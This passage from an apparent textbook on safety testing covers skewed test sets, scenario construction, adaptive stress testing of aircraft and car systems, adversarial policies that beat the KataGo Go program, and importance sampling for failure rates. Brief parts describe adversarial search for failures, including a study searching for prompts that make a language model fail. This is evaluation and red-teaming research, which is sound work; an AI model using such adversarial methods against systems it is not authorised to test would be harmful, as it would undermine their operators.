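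PDM-Closed's 24-point drop is much less informative. These scenes were chosen because PDM-Closed scored low on them, so its score would have dropped sharply even if it were as good as its rivals in hard scenes generally. PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned component to PDM-Closed, also lost 24 points in the original comparison. Choosing scenes by one policy's failures therefore also penalises policies that share its weaknesses.

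Cheng and colleagues used the two sets to compare PDM-Closed with their own learned planner, PlanTF. PDM-Closed scored 90.1 to PlanTF's 86.5 on the random set, but 65.1 to PlanTF's 72.7 on the hard one, and they concluded that rule-based planners have trouble with unusual situations. Their results with reactive traffic, in which other vehicles adjust to the car, give little support for this conclusion, because PDM-Closed scored higher on both the random set (91.6 to 80.6) and the hard one (75.2 to 61.7).

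*Reasoning Multi-Agent Behavioral Topology for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a better selection rule, which keeps scenes where a baseline planner scores below a threshold but the human driver scores close to the maximum. The human's high score shows that the scene can be driven well. The baseline shouldn't be one of the candidates or closely related to one. For the warehouse, selecting scenes by a description such as "forklift within five metres" is safer still, because it doesn't depend on any policy's failures, though many of those scenes will be easy.

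### Starting inside a dangerous state

If the log contains too few crossings, the engineers can start the simulator when a forklift appears, with the robot already moving. Each test episode then contains a crossing and takes only a few seconds to run, and the engineers can vary the distance and speed. This tests how the policy handles a crossing but not how often it gets into one, and a good policy may be safe mostly because it avoids them. If policy A approaches blind corners at 2 metres per second and policy B slows to 1, a test that starts both at 2 metres per second leaves out the benefit of B's slower approach.

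Some starting states are useless for testing because no action can prevent a failure. A robot moving at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 2 metres at 2 metres per second with braking of 1 metre per second squared. If the forklift blocks the whole aisle 1.5 metres ahead, every policy will fail. In other states a collision is still avoidable, but a competent policy would never reach them, for example halfway round a blind corner at full speed. Poor performance in those states is weak evidence about safety in use.

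Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, dealt with these problems when they built navhard, the harder test set for the second version of NAVSIM. It has 450 recorded scenes and 5,462 artificial follow-ups. They built the follow-ups in this way:

1. They took the human driver's position four seconds into each recorded scene.
2. Around it they placed alternative starting points, every half metre up to 2 metres to either side and every 5 metres along the road, within the range a car could reach by braking or accelerating.
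3. They gave each point a heading and recent motion from a similar human drive, since planners need these as input.
4. They removed points at which the car would already be colliding, off the road, facing the wrong way or running a red light.
5. They rendered what the car's cameras would see from each remaining point.

A planner plans a path from the recorded scene, then one from each follow-up. Follow-ups that start closer to the end of the planner's first path count for more. The weight before scaling is exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance between those two points and σ² = 0.1. Assuming d is in metres, a point 1 metre away gets less than 1% of the weight of a point at zero distance, so states the planner would be unlikely to enter have little influence. But the weights for each scene must add up to 1, so if every available point is far away, the nearest still gets most of the weight.

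Cao and colleagues checked that the artificial images weren't the main cause of low scores. Latent TransFuser scored 62.3 on the real images, 61.0 on rendered images of the same scenes, and 44.2 on the follow-ups. So rendering lowered its score by about 1 point and the shifted starts lowered it by about 17, though some of that larger drop may reflect changes in traffic during the four seconds. They also compared 83 simpler planners in the nuPlan simulator. Scores on the two-stage test had a correlation of 0.89 with full closed-loop scores, compared with 0.83 for a version without the follow-ups.

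Scores on navhard are much lower than those on navtest, NAVSIM's ordinary test set. DrivoR, which scored about 93 on the original benchmark, had 54.5 on the navhard leaderboard of March 2026. Harder scenes alone don't explain this difference, because the scoring rules also differ. The navhard score multiplies the result for the recorded scene by the weighted result for its follow-ups, so a planner that scores 0.75 in each stage gets 0.56 overall.

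### Constructing scenarios

Engineers can also script the dangerous event themselves. In the warehouse simulator, they could place a forklift behind a tall rack and have it drive out when the robot is three seconds away. Because the robot's approach triggers the event, slow and fast policies both meet the forklift. Constructed scenarios can include events that are not in the log, such as two forklifts crossing from opposite sides. They test how a policy handles situations the engineers thought of, and the results depend on how realistically the simulated forklift behaves.

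PDM-Closed's scores show how much an ordinary test can leave out. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that, with reactive traffic, it scored 92.3 on Val14 and 41.9 on interPlan, a set of 80 complex scenarios. The interPlan score also accounts for lane changes, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) suggests one cause of the drop. To get around a parked car, PDM-Closed has to move further from the middle of its lane than it normally does, and if it finds no safe option, it brakes and stays where it is. Presumably, a policy with this weakness can still do well on Val14 because blocked lanes are rare there. *AGENTS-LLM* calls Val14 saturated and interPlan too limited, and uses a language model to turn recorded scenes into new, harder ones.

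When a test scenario is made by editing a recorded scene, the original can serve as a control. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) pairs each constructed scenario with its unedited original and keeps only scenarios in which a collision is avoidable. In one group, another vehicle brakes and the planner has to brake in response. Flow Planner failed in 58% of these scenarios, compared with 9% of the originals, and Diffusion Planner failed in 15%, compared with 2%. In every failure in this group, the planner was at fault in a collision with the braking vehicle, so the added braking explains the increase well.

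Constructed sets tend to be small, however, and their subgroups even smaller. In the same work, Diffusion Planner's failure rate was 50 percentage points higher in turning scenarios than in their originals, but there were only four such scenarios, and the 95% interval ran from 0 to 100 points.

Policies can also rank differently on different kinds of constructed danger. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) scores eight planners by scenario type in the CARLA driving simulator. When something crossed the road, InterFuser scored 61.2, almost level with the best planners at 62.7. When roadworks blocked a two-way road, it scored 1.0 and the best planner scored 55.7. InterFuser's average over both types would depend mostly on how many scenarios of each the designers included.

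Many constructed scenarios also tend to be variants of a few recorded scenes, so the bootstrap should draw whole groups of variants. On navhard, the 5,912 recorded and rendered frames form only 225 groups. A program can also search for hard scenarios, as the section on adversarial search describes.

### When the order of two policies reverses

Suppose the engineers retrain both policies from the first section. Policy A now fails in 20% of episodes with a crossing and 0.1% of ordinary ones. Policy B fails in 5% and 0.5%, respectively. The engineers build a test in which half the episodes contain a crossing.

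| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in crossing episodes | 20% | 5% |
| Failures in ordinary episodes | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Failures in the half-and-half test | 10.05% | 2.75% |
| Failure rate if 1% of episodes have a crossing | 0.30% | 0.55% |
| Cost per 100 episodes if a crossing failure costs 10 and an ordinary one costs 1 | 2.10 | 1.00 |

Policy B does far better than policy A in the half-and-half test, but it would fail almost twice as often in the warehouse, because only one episode in a hundred there involves a crossing and policy B does worse in the rest.

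All of these figures come from the same kind of weighted sum as the earlier one for familiar and rearranged aisles. If group g makes up a share p_g of episodes and the policy fails in a fraction f_g of them, the failure rate is

p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + …

For policy A in the warehouse, this is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.299%. Replacing the shares with 0.5 and 0.5 gives the half-and-half result. To include costs, the engineers multiply each term by the cost of a failure in that group, c_g:

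p₁c₁f₁ + p₂c₂f₂ + …

If hitting a forklift costs ten times as much as an ordinary collision with a shelf, B is the better choice again. If all failures cost the same, B is better when crossings occur in more than 2.6% of episodes. When crossings occur in 1% of episodes, B is better if a crossing failure costs more than 2.64 times as much as an ordinary one.

The share of crossings is also an estimate. Ten crossings in 1,000 episodes give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The whole interval is below 2.6%, so policy A would fail less often at any share in that range, if the failure rates within each group are right and both policies meet crossings equally often.

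Measuring the failure rate in each group requires enough episodes from that group. A half-and-half test of 200 episodes contains 100 ordinary ones. If a policy fails in none of them, its failure rate on ordinary episodes could still be 3%, six times policy B's. The crossings should therefore be added to the ordinary test set instead of replacing part of it.

Reweighting corrects how often crossings occur, but not which kinds of crossings the test contains. If the engineers collected only close calls and most real crossings happen ten metres away, the 20% figure will be higher than the figure in actual use. Weighting near and far crossings separately would help, as long as each group still has enough episodes. Dividing the crossings ever more finely eventually gives each test case its own importance weight.

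Waymo's comparison with human drivers uses the same weighted sum on real data. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The simple average over Waymo's five areas is 4.17, but the company reports a benchmark of 3.77, which weights each area by the miles Waymo's cars drove there. Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive within each city, since some streets are more dangerous than others. Its 2023 post lists other conditions that can affect the comparison, including weather and time of day.

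Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, found a trade-off within a single driving system that resembles the one between policies A and B. They added a rule that shortens the planned path if it goes more than 3 metres past the point where a vision-language model estimates the car has to stop. The rule raised the navhard score by 0.3 points, which is within the noise, and lowered the navtest score from 90.2 to 88.2.

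In an exploratory analysis, the rule helped mainly in scenes where the original planner failed, and it did harm in other scenes. An earlier version of the vision-language model was within 2 metres of the true distance in only about three quarters of scenes, so the rule presumably sometimes stops the car for no reason. A team that looked only at navhard would have seen no sign of this harm.

### Choosing a small set of test cases

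A large collection of dangerous scenarios may take too long to run on every new version of a policy. Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, developed a method called RPOSST for picking a few cases that give nearly the same scores as the whole collection. It works as follows:

1. Run some existing policies on every case and record the results. Call the result of policy j on case i aᵢⱼ.
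2. For each possible small set of cases, choose weights ŵᵢ for the cases in it. The other cases get weight 0.
3. Compare the small test with the full one. If the full test has weights wᵢ, the error for policy j is |Σ ŵᵢaᵢⱼ − Σ wᵢaᵢⱼ|.
4. Draw N combinations of a policy and a set of full-test weights, and average the error over the k worst.
5. Adjust the weights ŵᵢ to reduce that average, repeat, and finally keep the set with the smallest error.

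The full-test weights vary because priorities may change. If the warehouse company later decides that collisions with forklifts matter more than it first thought, the small test should still give scores close to those of the full test. Looking at the worst combinations rather than the average protects against a small test that gives accurate scores for most policies but very inaccurate scores for a few.

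In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the full collection consisted of races against 46 opponents. RPOSST reduced it to two opponents and picked the same two in 90 of 100 runs with different policies held out. One opponent won about half of its races. The other was weaker, so losing to it identified the worst policies, and the best ones almost always beat it. Races against these two identified the same top three policies as races against all 46.

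When a collision counted against the policy, all the methods that Morrill and colleagues compared had larger errors, and RPOSST was no better than several simpler ones. This is a serious limitation for the warehouse because a safety test is meant to measure collisions.

The mathematical guarantee also extends to a new policy only if its results are a mixture of the results of the policies from step 1. Suppose each of those policies handled forklifts equally well from the left and the right. RPOSST could then drop the crossings from the left and double the weight of those from the right without error. If a later policy had a fault that affected only its view to the left, the small test would miss it. The engineers could use such a test to discard weak candidates early, but they should run the full collection on any policy they intend to release.

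## Searching for failures with an adversary

Constructed scenarios contain only the dangers that engineers thought of. To find others, engineers can have a program search for forklift movements that make the robot crash. This search is itself a sequential decision problem. The program, called an *adversary*, chooses how the robot's surroundings behave at each step, and the robot, whose policy stays fixed, is part of the adversary's environment. The adversary earns a reward when the robot fails, so the methods that train policies can also train adversaries.

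An adversary with complete freedom will nearly always succeed, which makes its success uninformative. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane too late for us to avoid it. The method therefore looks for the most likely failure.

### How adaptive stress testing works

At each step the adversary picks a *disturbance* x, which can be anything random in the surroundings, such as a forklift's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. The engineers supply a model p(x | s) of how likely each disturbance is in state s. They also define the failure set E, which for the warehouse robot contains every state in which it has hit something.

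The simulator needs three functions:

- *Initialize* returns the simulation to its starting state.
- *Step* applies one disturbance, lets the tested policy respond and moves the simulation forward. It returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether the new state is in E, and the *miss distance*, such as the smallest gap so far between robot and forklift.
- *IsTerminal* reports whether the run has ended, either in a failure or because time ran out.

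The adversary needs no other access, so engineers can test a policy whose internal workings they can't see. Its aim is to find the disturbances that maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), subject to s_T being in E.

Suppose that at each step a forklift driver carries on with probability 90%, slows down with probability 9% and swerves with probability 1%. Over ten steps, a particular path with one swerve has probability 0.01 × 0.9⁹ = 0.39%, and one with three slowdowns has probability 0.09³ × 0.9⁷ = 0.035%. If both end in a collision, the search should rank the path with the swerve higher, because it is 11 times as likely.

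Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so the method replaces the product with a sum of logarithms. The adversary receives:

- log p(x | s) for each disturbance,
- a fixed bonus R_E if the run ends in E,
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance.

Before the bonus, the swerve path scores −5.6 and the slowdown path −8.0, so the more likely collision ranks higher. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure, because a near miss scores better than a wide one.

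The bonus has to be large enough for collisions to score higher than near misses. If it were zero, a run in which the forklift carried straight on and passed 1 metre from the robot would score 10 × ln 0.9 − 1 = −2.1. This is higher than the score for either collision, so the adversary would learn to produce harmless near misses.

### Searching the possible futures

With three choices at each of ten steps, there are already 59,049 possible futures. Lee and colleagues used runs of up to 50 steps with continuous disturbances, far too many to try them all. They used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of the disturbances tried so far:

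1. Start from the initial state and follow disturbances already in the tree. Choose the one with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the average total reward that followed it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the state, and c is a constant. The second term favours disturbances that the search has rarely tried.
2. From time to time, add a new disturbance drawn at random from the model.
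3. On reaching a state that is new to the tree, finish the run with random disturbances.
4. Use the total reward to update Q for every choice along the way, and keep the best run found so far.

The internal state of the tested software was hidden, so the search could not save a state and return to it. Instead, the adversary chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can revisit a state by replaying the seeds that led there. Engineers can replay a failure in the same way.

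A neural network trained by reinforcement learning can replace the tree search. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) trained a single network to find failures from a range of starting positions and speeds, which avoids running a new search for each starting condition.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues developed the method to test ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and instructs them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. Lee and colleagues defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

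The adversary controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. The likelihood of each manoeuvre came from a statistical model of radar data from across US airspace. The pilots always obeyed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one.

The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 search iterations each, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Random simulation found no near-collisions in two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time as the search.

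In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the instruction but before the pilots responded, so the pilot told to climb was by then below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found cases in which each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three ended up with the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which suggests the search was finding real faults.

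### Failures of one system and not the other

A team replacing an old system also needs to know what the new one does worse. *Differential adaptive stress testing* runs the two systems in side-by-side simulators with the same seeds. The adversary gains the bonus if the new system fails and loses it if the old one does. The miss distances also count with opposite signs, so the search pushes the new system towards failure and the old one away from it.

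Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each.

| System that failed while the other didn't | Runs with a near-collision | Different starting situations |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | 39 | 22 |

They find it reassuring that the search found 39% more failures for TCAS, since random simulation also favours ACAS X. The count alone is weak evidence because many of the runs share a starting situation. Counting situations instead gives 22 against 10, which is still borderline (p ≈ 0.05 if the situations are independent). The random simulations are much more convincing. In about 6 million encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 0.0218% with TCAS and 0.0174% with ACAS X.

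The individual failures are more useful than the failure count. ACAS X tends to warn later than TCAS. Warning later avoids many unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The designers could then decide whether fewer false alarms were worth that risk. The warehouse engineers could likewise search for forklift crossings where the new policy fails but the old controller doesn't.

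### A car at a pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car with a target speed of 25 miles per hour approaching a pedestrian crossing. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of them. The car followed a simple driving rule that ignored people until they stepped into the road.

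The researchers compared tree search with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. In the table, a score closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Scenario | Tree search | Tree search, ignoring sensor errors | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 metres from the middle of the lane | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 metres away | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
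| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Both methods found collisions every time, but the network's collisions were always more likely. Tree search left small, unnecessary sensor errors throughout its runs, but the network's collisions were still more likely without counting these errors. The "most likely failure" a search returns is therefore only the most likely one it has found.

Koren and colleagues also state that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search. Their figures support this for the first and third scenarios but not for the second, where the network used 800,000 steps and tree search 1.85 million. Each tree-search figure is the average for one run multiplied by 100, to allow for repeating the search.

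In the first and third scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car, so the car's designers had nothing to fix. In the second, the pedestrian walked across at a steady pace. The car was at fault because it didn't monitor people approaching the kerb, and the researchers suggest extending its sensing range beyond the road.

### The worst, the most likely and all the others

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tests collision avoidance for ships. It distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely one and estimating the probability of failure. A team may also want to find the most harmful failure, however unlikely it is.

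Knowing the worst possible failure helps engineers set limits that should hold whatever the policy does. If the worst collision could break somebody's leg, they might lower the robot's top speed or fence off the walkway. Adaptive stress testing doesn't search for the worst failure, because its reward is the same for a scraped shelf as for a crushed foot. To search for it, the engineers would need to add a bonus to the reward that grows with the damage.

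Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, changed the reward in a related way. They tested a car on a simulated motorway where the adversary controlled eight other vehicles at once, choosing actions such as "brake" and "change lane". They had no good model of how likely each combination of actions was. They asked people to label dangerous states, trained a classifier on the labels, and rewarded the adversary for reaching states classified as dangerous.

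In one set-up, the median share of a failure spent breaking a formal set of safe-driving rules rose from 21% to 32%, so the search found failures with longer stretches of unsafe driving. However, because the reward leaves out probabilities, it does not favour common failures over extremely rare ones.

Knowing the most likely failure helps engineers decide what to fix first, but that failure may make up very little of the total risk. Suppose one way of crashing has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode, and 1,000 other ways each have a probability of 1 in 100,000. If no two can happen in the same episode, the failure rate is 0.01% + 1% = 1.01%. Fixing the most likely failure would remove about a hundredth of that rate.

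To decide whether to release the robot, the engineers need the combined probability of all its failures. No search can list every failure, but they can estimate that probability from a sample, using the method in the next section.

### What success and failure of the search mean

The share of searches that find a failure depends partly on how much computing time they get, so it is not a failure rate. The aircraft search found near-collisions in 18% of two-aircraft encounters, about 1,000 times the 0.0174% from random simulation. The random simulations used a later version of ACAS X, but most of the difference surely comes from searching each encounter thousands of times for a failure. With more computing time, the search found more near-collisions in the same system.

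The likelihood of a failure doesn't give the failure rate either. One of the near-collisions had a likelihood of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but this is a probability density, so its value depends on the units of the disturbances. It is useful for ranking similar paths in the same model, but it isn't the probability that a flight ends that way.

The same caution applies to language models. *CART* (2026) compares an adaptive search for prompts that make a model fail with a fixed set of prompts. Most of the search's tests fell into two categories, one of which was false claims that build on one another. The model failed most often on prompts meant to expose its identity, though the search tested fewer of these. *CART* notes that the share of tests in a category reflects how the search allocated its tests, not how common the problem is in use.

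A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. For the 82 two-aircraft encounters without a near-collision, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed it. The rule of three doesn't apply, because it requires independent episodes from the deployment distribution, and an adversary's runs are neither independent nor typical. An empty result can also be misleading. Judging by random simulation alone, none of the encounters in their comparison would have seemed dangerous.

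Searches also depend on assumptions about where failures lie. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) trains a *surrogate*, a model that predicts in which scenarios the tested policy will fail, and corrects it as real results come in. The surrogate makes the search more efficient, but in complex systems a poor initial surrogate can slow the search down.

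Testing only the hardest cases can also miss failures in easier ones. For example, a robot that handles two forklifts well might still hit a single stationary one. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) starts with the most difficult tasks but recommends spreading tests evenly over all possible inputs if those tasks reveal no failures.

The engineers can check their search by planting a fault in a copy of the policy, for example by making the copy ignore forklifts from the left. If the adversary can't find the planted fault, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that the policy has none.

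### Implausible and unavoidable accidents

A common objection to adversarial testing, and a fair one for many early methods, is that it produces accidents that would never happen or that no policy could prevent. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2023) points out that methods which reward only danger can produce strange crashes, such as two cars colliding rear to rear. Engineers who redesign a policy to prevent such crashes may make it worse in ordinary traffic.

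The probability model in adaptive stress testing is meant to prevent this, but it helps only if it is accurate. In some of the aircraft failures, a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. The simulation left out the earlier alert about nearby traffic that real pilots receive, so Lee and colleagues consider these failures even rarer than their model implied.

To keep the adversary's driving natural, Hao and colleagues train a model to imitate drivers recorded in real traffic on motorways and in cities. They then reward the adversary both for creating danger and for driving as the model would. This should remove the strangest crashes, but it could also miss real dangers. For example, recordings of ordinary traffic contain few drunk drivers, so the adversary may never behave like one.

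Sitorus and colleagues also restrict the adversary's actions. In earlier tests of ship collision avoidance, the adversary controlled another ship's acceleration at short, regular intervals, and the ship could end up steering continuously at its target. Their adversary instead chooses points for the ship to sail to. It can choose a new point only when the ship has reached the previous one, and each point must bring the ship closer to its destination.

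The first version of this method found only near-collisions, which could mean either that the tested system was good or that the restrictions were too tight. The 2026 version lets the adversary control several ships at once, which makes collisions easier to cause without making any one ship behave strangely.

Plausible accidents can still be unavoidable. Koren and colleagues propose restricting E to collisions for which the car is responsible, which would exclude the cases where pedestrians walked into it. This requires a formal definition of responsibility, which they left to future work.

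*Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance* (Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill, 2024) avoids the question of blame by penalising the adversary for crashes. The adversary drives ahead of the tested car and earns the most reward when the gap shrinks to 25 centimetres without a collision. The idea is that other drivers can behave more aggressively around a safer car without causing a crash, so the adversary's aggressiveness measures the car's safety.

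They tested two versions of one driving rule, with minimum gaps of 10 and 20 metres, and trained three adversaries against each. None of the six adversaries caused a crash in 200 test scenarios. The adversaries trained against the more cautious car braked harder, as the researchers had predicted. The test was small, and they chose the two cars so that the safer one was obvious in advance.

Zhu and colleagues also discard states with less than 0.2 seconds to a collision, because by then the adversary's action can no longer affect the outcome. A fixed limit like this is too lenient for deciding whether the tested car could have avoided a crash. By the stopping-distance formula from the previous section, a car closing on another at speed v and braking at rate a must start braking at least v/(2a) seconds before the collision. In their simulation, the car can brake at up to 6 metres per second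 squared. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, 0.2 seconds is enough only for closing speeds up to 2.4 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 0.83 seconds.

For the warehouse robot, the engineers could replay the forklift's movements from each failure and search for robot actions that would have avoided the collision. If they find none, they can set the failure aside as probably unavoidable. If they find some, they still have to check whether the robot had enough information to choose them. For example, the robot could avoid a forklift hidden behind a rack by stopping before it emerges, but because the robot can't see the forklift, its policy would have to slow down at every such rack.

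Differential testing also gives some evidence that a failure was avoidable, because the baseline system didn't fail in a run with the same seeds. The evidence isn't conclusive, since once the two systems act differently, their simulations reach different states, and the same seeds can then produce different disturbances.

### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

In a game, an opponent who wants to win could plausibly make any legal move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go-playing program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The adversaries could see how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but they couldn't see its weights. KataGo didn't learn during the attack.

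The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead before each move). After the researchers added a rule against premature passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the protected program, got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was usually above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary itself loses to human amateurs.

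KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which this attack was under way. The table shows the second adversary's results before and after this change. A "visit" is one position that KataGo examines while looking ahead. At 4,096 visits per move, the original KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

| KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary | Adversary's wins | Games |
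|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,096 | Original | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | Original | 82% | 50 |
| Original | 10 million | Original | 72% | 50 |
| Retrained | 32 | Original | 0% | 50 |
| Retrained | 4,096 | Trained further | 47% | 400 |
| Retrained | 100,000 | Trained further | 17.5% | 40 |

More search helped KataGo but didn't remove the weakness, and 10 million visits can take over an hour per move. Retraining seemed to work completely until the researchers trained the adversary further against the new networks. The adversary then used a slightly different version of the same attack to win almost half its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. By the rule of three, 50 games without a loss put KataGo's true loss rate below about 6%, but only against that adversary. A fair test of a repaired policy therefore needs an adversary trained against that policy.

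KataGo had been widely used since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program without computer help. Others used the attack to beat several other leading programs.

From a log of KataGo's earlier games, engineers would have estimated that such positions almost never occur. That estimate stopped being useful once opponents knew how to create them. If people have a reason to make a policy fail, the probabilities p(x | s) estimated from past episodes can be badly wrong, and engineers also need to know how hard a failure is to find.

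Computing time roughly measures that difficulty. Training the first adversary took 20 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing time used to train KataGo. The second took 2,223 days, or 14%, and the further training took another 1,155. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind could eventually mean that exploiting KataGo takes too much computing time to be practical.

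## From a skewed test to an expected failure rate

An adversarial search shows that the warehouse robot can crash, and a skewed test set shows how it handles dangerous states. To decide on a release, the engineers also need its failure rate in deployment. They can't get this directly from either result, because dangerous states are far more common in both than in the warehouse. If the episodes fall into a few groups, the engineers can multiply each group's failure rate by its share in deployment and add the results. *Importance sampling* extends this to individual test cases. The engineers can choose cases unevenly, then weight each failure to correct for this.

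### Weighting each failure

Let x be a test case, for example the positions and speeds of the robot and a forklift at the start of an episode. Let p(x) be the probability of the case in deployment and q(x) the probability that the engineers draw it for the test. The distribution q is the *proposal distribution*. The same case may end in a collision on one run and safely on the next, because the engineers don't control everything that happens, such as sensor noise. If f(x) is the probability that case x ends in a failure, the failure rate is

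F = Σ p(x) f(x),

summed over all cases.

The engineers draw n cases from q and run them. Let Cᵢ be 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) be its importance weight. The estimated failure rate is

(w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ) / n.

A case that is ten times as likely in the test as in deployment has a weight of 0.1, so ten collisions there count as one. The expected value of each term in the sum is

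Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) = F.

The proposal cancels out of the expected value, so the estimate is *unbiased* (correct on average) whichever proposal the engineers use. The weights for another policy's log work the same way, but they correct for a change in the policy rather than in the situations.

The cancellation requires q(x) to be above zero for every case that can occur in deployment and can fail. A test could easily break this rule. In *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) tested an emergency system for self-driving cars in simulated traffic with unusually aggressive drivers, then used importance weights to calculate the collision rate in natural traffic. The aggressive drivers aimed to stay 0.3 to 0.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. If a test draws drivers only from that range, q(x)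 is zero for a driver who stays one second behind, and the estimate leaves out every collision with such drivers.

### The best proposal distribution

All proposals that meet this condition give the right answer on average, so the best one is the one whose estimates vary least. The variance of a single term wC is the expected value of its square minus F². Since C is 0 or 1, C² = C, and the expected square is

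Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)]² × f(x) = Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x).

The engineers can change only q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because the values of q(x) add up to 1,

(Σ p(x)√f(x))² ≤ Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x).

The two sides are equal when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x), so this proposal has the smallest variance. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives this proof.

The square root appears because part of the randomness is outside the engineers' control. If they controlled all of it, each case would either always fail or never fail, so f would be 1 or 0 and equal to its own square root. The best test would then contain only failing cases, in proportion to p. Every term would equal F, so the variance would be zero. In practice, many cases fail only occasionally, so the engineers have to run them many times to see any failures.

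Suppose the warehouse robot collides in 4% of episodes with a forklift crossing and in 0.01% of ordinary ones. Crossings occur in 1% of episodes, so

F = 0.01 × 0.04 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000499,

or about one collision in 2,000 episodes. For crossings, p√f is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. For ordinary episodes, it is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The best test therefore has 0.002/(0.002 + 0.0099) = 17% crossings. A collision at a crossing then has a weight of about 0.06, and a collision in an ordinary episode has a weight of about 1.19.

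The table shows how many tests the engineers need for a standard error of a tenth of the true failure rate.

| Share of crossings in the test | Average estimate | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (same as in deployment) | 0.050% | 200,000 |
| 17% (best) | 0.050% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 0.050% | 82,000 |
| 80% | 0.050% | 199,000 |
| 95% | 0.050% | 789,000 |
| 100% | 0.040% | Always about a fifth too low |

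The best proposal reduces the variance, and so the number of tests needed, by a factor of about 3.5. The gain is fairly small because a fifth of all collisions happen in ordinary episodes, and the engineers still need many ordinary tests to measure them.

About 80% of the robot's collisions happen at crossings, but making 80% of the tests crossings has almost no advantage over random testing. With even more crossings, the estimate becomes worse than one from random testing, because a single collision away from a crossing gets so much weight, about 20 when 95% of tests are crossings.

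A test with only crossings is the most misleading. Its estimates look very precise because they have about 130 times less variance than those from random testing, but they miss a fifth of all failures.

The best proposal depends on f, which the engineers don't know before they test. They need some idea of which cases are dangerous, but they don't need the exact value of f, since any share of crossings between 1% and about 80% beats random testing in this example.

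### Learning from weaker versions of a policy

Uesato and colleagues estimated f with a neural network, the *failure predictor*. Training it on the finished policy's failures would have taken too long because they were so rare. A typical version of their policy for keeping a simulated humanoid standing fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and its training had used fewer than 300,000. They instead trained the predictor on existing records from earlier in training, when the policy failed much more often, so they didn't need to run extra episodes. The predictor also received the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the policy's actions, so it could learn how failures changed as the policy improved.

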